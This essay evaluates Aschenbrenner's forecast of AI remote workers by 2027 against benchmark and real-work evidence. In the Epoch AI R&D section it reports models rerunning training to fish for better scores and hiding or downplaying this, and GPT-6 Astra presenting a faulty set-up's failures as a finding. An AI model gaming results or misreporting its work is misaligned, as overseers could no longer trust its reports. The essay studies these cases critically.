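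The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

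A success rate of 50% is also rather low for an employee. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), showed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's early data well. Under this model, an agent with half-life h completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent that completes week-long (40-hour) tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

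Ord left open whether the model would hold for other tasks, and later evidence suggests that it is too simple. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would come out the same way all six times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the longer tasks would offer fifteen times as many chances to fail.

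Data from inside the AI companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but the rate varies widely with the kind of work. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

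Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to estimate 80% horizons for real research work. They are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, in Faisal's summary, and extrapolations from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. This is a serious gap, though an 80% horizon is a harsh measure for messy work. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not get above 80%. The OpenAI figures of 80% success at 16 minutes and roughly 46% at three hours also fit a constant risk of failure over time badly, since that would predict about 8% success at three hours.

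So failures seem to cluster in particular tasks, which helps Aschenbrenner's case because it makes length alone less of an obstacle than the compounding argument implies. But an agent that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks something the task requires, and trying again won't help.

### Unlocked or trained

Reasoning models are roughly what Aschenbrenner proposed, but researchers disagree about whether their reinforcement learning released an ability or created one.

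Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), let models attempt each problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already reach. But Liu, Diao and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of problems, and it learned to solve some logic puzzles that its base model never solved in any number of attempts.

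These findings are compatible, since short training may mostly bring out old abilities while long training adds new ones. The distinction is also less clear for long tasks. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. One could call the ability latent because the model sometimes succeeds, but it would be too unreliable to use. Training that raises the rate to 99.9% per step gives about 90% success over the whole task, and whether to call that unlocking an ability or teaching one is partly a matter of taste.

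The answer matters more for how much the fixes cost and how widely they apply. If the ability is latent, a small amount of training should bring it out quickly across many kinds of work. If developers have to train it, Aschenbrenner's premise is false as he stated it, but his date could still be right if they have enough computation and suitable tasks. Progress might then slow as the training gets expensive. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the rapid growth in early 2026, predicts such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The doubling time reported in November does not yet show one.

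The bigger problem for the forecast is the range of tasks that training can improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where no program can check the answer. kruer goes further, arguing that developers can now teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success, but that the skill barely extends beyond similar tasks. This is hard to reconcile with agents that handle hundreds of varied software tasks, but the general worry has some support. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. A year earlier, every model had fallen clearly below METR's bar on this task, and Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar".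 Models are therefore improving at judgement too, but the claim of latent ability has less evidence here than for any other part of a researcher's job.

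## Whether benchmark scores show that a system can do a job

Aschenbrenner puts GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student, largely because of its exam results. He then argues that another jump of the same size, together with the three fixes, would produce a drop-in remote worker. Both steps assume that a system that does well on tests of a skill could also use that skill at work.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about the tests themselves were good. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on GPQA, and he expected models to beat the benchmark within a generation or two. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) reports later scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and says the forecast came true almost exactly on time. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, came out after the essay. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and Latent Space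 reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

### High-school students have jobs

Kannegieter objected to the first step because high-school students can do many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't, such as driving or dealing with a car dealership's customers without causing a viral disaster. If models were as smart as these students, he argued, they would already be doing much more of this work on their own. He also thought putting people and models on one scale hides how differently their abilities are distributed. A typical student, for example, can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can almost certainly be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief.

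Driving is a poor example, since Aschenbrenner forecasts only remote work. Customer service is a better one because much of it takes place in text.

An employer can learn something about a person from an exam score because nearly everyone who passes also has many ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as remembering what the boss asked for last week. Models can pass without these abilities. GPT-4 could do well on an exam despite having no long-term memory, so its score was weaker evidence that it could hold a job than the same score would be for a student.

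Aschenbrenner can accept nearly all of this, because he also thought that GPT-4 lacked these ordinary abilities and proposed fixes. But if he does, the exam scores give little support to the second step. His case for an AI remote worker depends on whether the fixes work, and higher scores on similar exams can't show whether they do.

### What tests leave out

Epoch AI researchers Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate usefulness. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the test. More realistic tasks only partly solve the problem. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations, yet Epoch AI found that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Brand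 and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and two similar benchmarks to track real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

A test question usually comes with the information needed to answer it, whereas an employee often has to work out what the manager wants and find out things that only a colleague knows. Kannegieter stresses that most expertise has never been written down, and that some experts couldn't write theirs down. This limits Aschenbrenner's onboarding fix, since a model can read every document and message a company has and still miss whatever nobody recorded.

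People pick up much of this by doing the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models get better with experience. The results, published in July, suggest that they struggle to. Playing a board game is very different from office work, but the test does separate what a model learns from what it already knew.

Average scores also don't show how much rare mistakes cost. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 on every task but makes one mistake in a hundred, which costs $10,000 to fix. The firm loses an average of $50 per task. If the agent makes one such mistake in a thousand, the firm gains an average of $40 per task. The two agents would look almost identical on a benchmark, with scores of 99% and 99.9%.

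Kannegieter was mainly thinking of hallucinations here, and this part of the objection has weakened. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI and says that its remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. His definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he notes are just one of many parts of most actual jobs.

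### One bug fix, two graders

The clearest measurement of the gap between passing a test and doing a job comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have screened for errors. Epoch AI explains that a program checks the model's change by running tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

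Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty list. Making it return zero instead could pass both sets of tests. The project's maintainers will also ask whether zero is the right answer, whether the same problem exists elsewhere, and whether the next reader will understand the code.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 bugs and requests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

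Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. OpenAI has pointed out that automatic tests can also be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular fix. That seems to have mattered little here. When METR had maintainers review some of the changes that failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

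METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and better instructions might fix many of the complaints. Aschenbrenner could reasonably call these limits hobbling. The models were also improving in ways the acceptance rate didn't measure. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were due to untidy code, where the earlier model had failed the tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

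The result helps to explain why METR found in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40–52% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Checking and repairing plausible code takes time that the benchmark score doesn't include.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests work closer to what a remote worker does. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. They include 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

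When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, in July 2026, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, about double the rate of Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had better scaffolding, including a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. So some of the increase is probably unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense, though the published scores don't show how much.

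The critic helped because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. An AI judge was also too generous, and would have given GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, when human judges gave it 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, and the Center for AI Safety considers operating such software one of current agents' weakest skills.

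AI systems are quickly getting better at using computers. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. Aschenbrenner thought computer use was the most straightforward fix, and systems can clearly now do it to some extent, though not yet at the level of a professional designer.

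The index is direct evidence against the claim that AI can already do any remote job. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which requires no ring design or animation. Epoch AI's tests on its own work are more relevant because they include planning research, running experiments and writing up the results. In the October 2026 round, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

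Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% is "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those pieces of work. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A competent junior researcher might set the limit too low, but presenting the failures as a finding would be more worrying because it turns a faulty set-up into a false result.

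In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This is good evidence for the objection, because it shows that two models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently at work.

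The absence of any passes is less striking because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the tasks that models can do lowers the pass rate on a test. The rise in the best average, from 65% to 82% in about a month, is probably more informative, to the extent that the two rounds are comparable.

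### Research as the threshold

Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that the essay's main argument only requires AI to do AI research, not every job, because automated researchers would speed up everything else. This is a fair reading of the 2027 date, but it is hard to reconcile with his definition of AGI, which includes almost any remote job.

The leading laboratories are openly trying to build automated researchers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was finally the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space. But in OpenAI's account of its own research, its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

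Some parts of the job already suit agents very well. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) describes a GPU kernel, code that makes calculations run efficiently on an AI chip, which Fable wrote for a public benchmark. It ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised standard version, while the next-best attempt, by Opus 4.8, ran 14.4 times as fast. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees this as a hint of broader automation. The kernel is a real contribution to AI research, but speed is a very clear goal for an agent to work towards.

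Epoch AI tested models on a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading and 15% after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods.

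Both models also misrepresented their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't report its reruns at all. A laboratory could not let such agents work alone for weeks, because somebody would have to check every result.

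The 15% itself is harder to interpret because it comes from a single paper, and a successful paper is a demanding standard. Most people who try to invent a training method don't produce one that good. But newer models that had apparently memorised the paper also failed to match it, so the difficulty wasn't only in having the idea. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

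### Slow adoption, and a deadline in 2027

Aschenbrenner expected companies to be slow to adopt AI that still took a lot of work to integrate, so muted economic effects in 2026 are compatible with his forecast. But slow adoption can't explain why METR's maintainers, the judges of the freelance projects and Epoch's staff rejected work they examined directly. It will also be a less convincing explanation for muted economic effects after 2027, because if drop-in workers exist by then, their effects should appear fairly soon.

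The forecast looks better in the 2026 retrospectives than in tests of real work, partly because the retrospectives rely on benchmarks. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, published in June 2026, marks Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 as "on track", citing about 83% on GDPval and 80% on a coding benchmark. This repeats the inference that Kannegieter disputed. The scorecard also sets a better test, which is that it will change the grade to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, models can't do most representative entry-level office tasks from start to finish without a person fixing their work. Epoch's results suggest that the grade could change, though Epoch's tasks are harder than entry-level work.

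The scorecard marks the AI-researcher claim as "open" because nobody had demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish. It will mark the claim wrong in January 2028 if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. The scorecard's author has not yet defined that phrase, and discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text and that Claude gathered the evidence. The scorecard also cites Jamie Harris's evaluation from March 2026, in which Claude did the substantive analysis and which found that models had met the benchmarks but that the shocking leap the essay described hadn't been felt. Dubach gives Aschenbrenner most credit for longer thinking, because he predicted reasoning models before any had been released. These are useful collections of evidence, but two rely heavily on AI analysis, and their agreement shouldn't count as several independent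 judgements.

The strongest reply is that the deadline is still almost 13 months away. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in eight months. If they kept growing at that rate from July 2026, the automation rate would reach about 93% by the end of 2027. If the logarithm of the odds grew half as fast, the automation rate would reach about 61%. Two data points are very weak evidence of a trend, especially when the scaffolding changed between them, and the remaining projects may be harder. Still, a low score in 2026 is poor evidence that the score will be low at the end of 2027.
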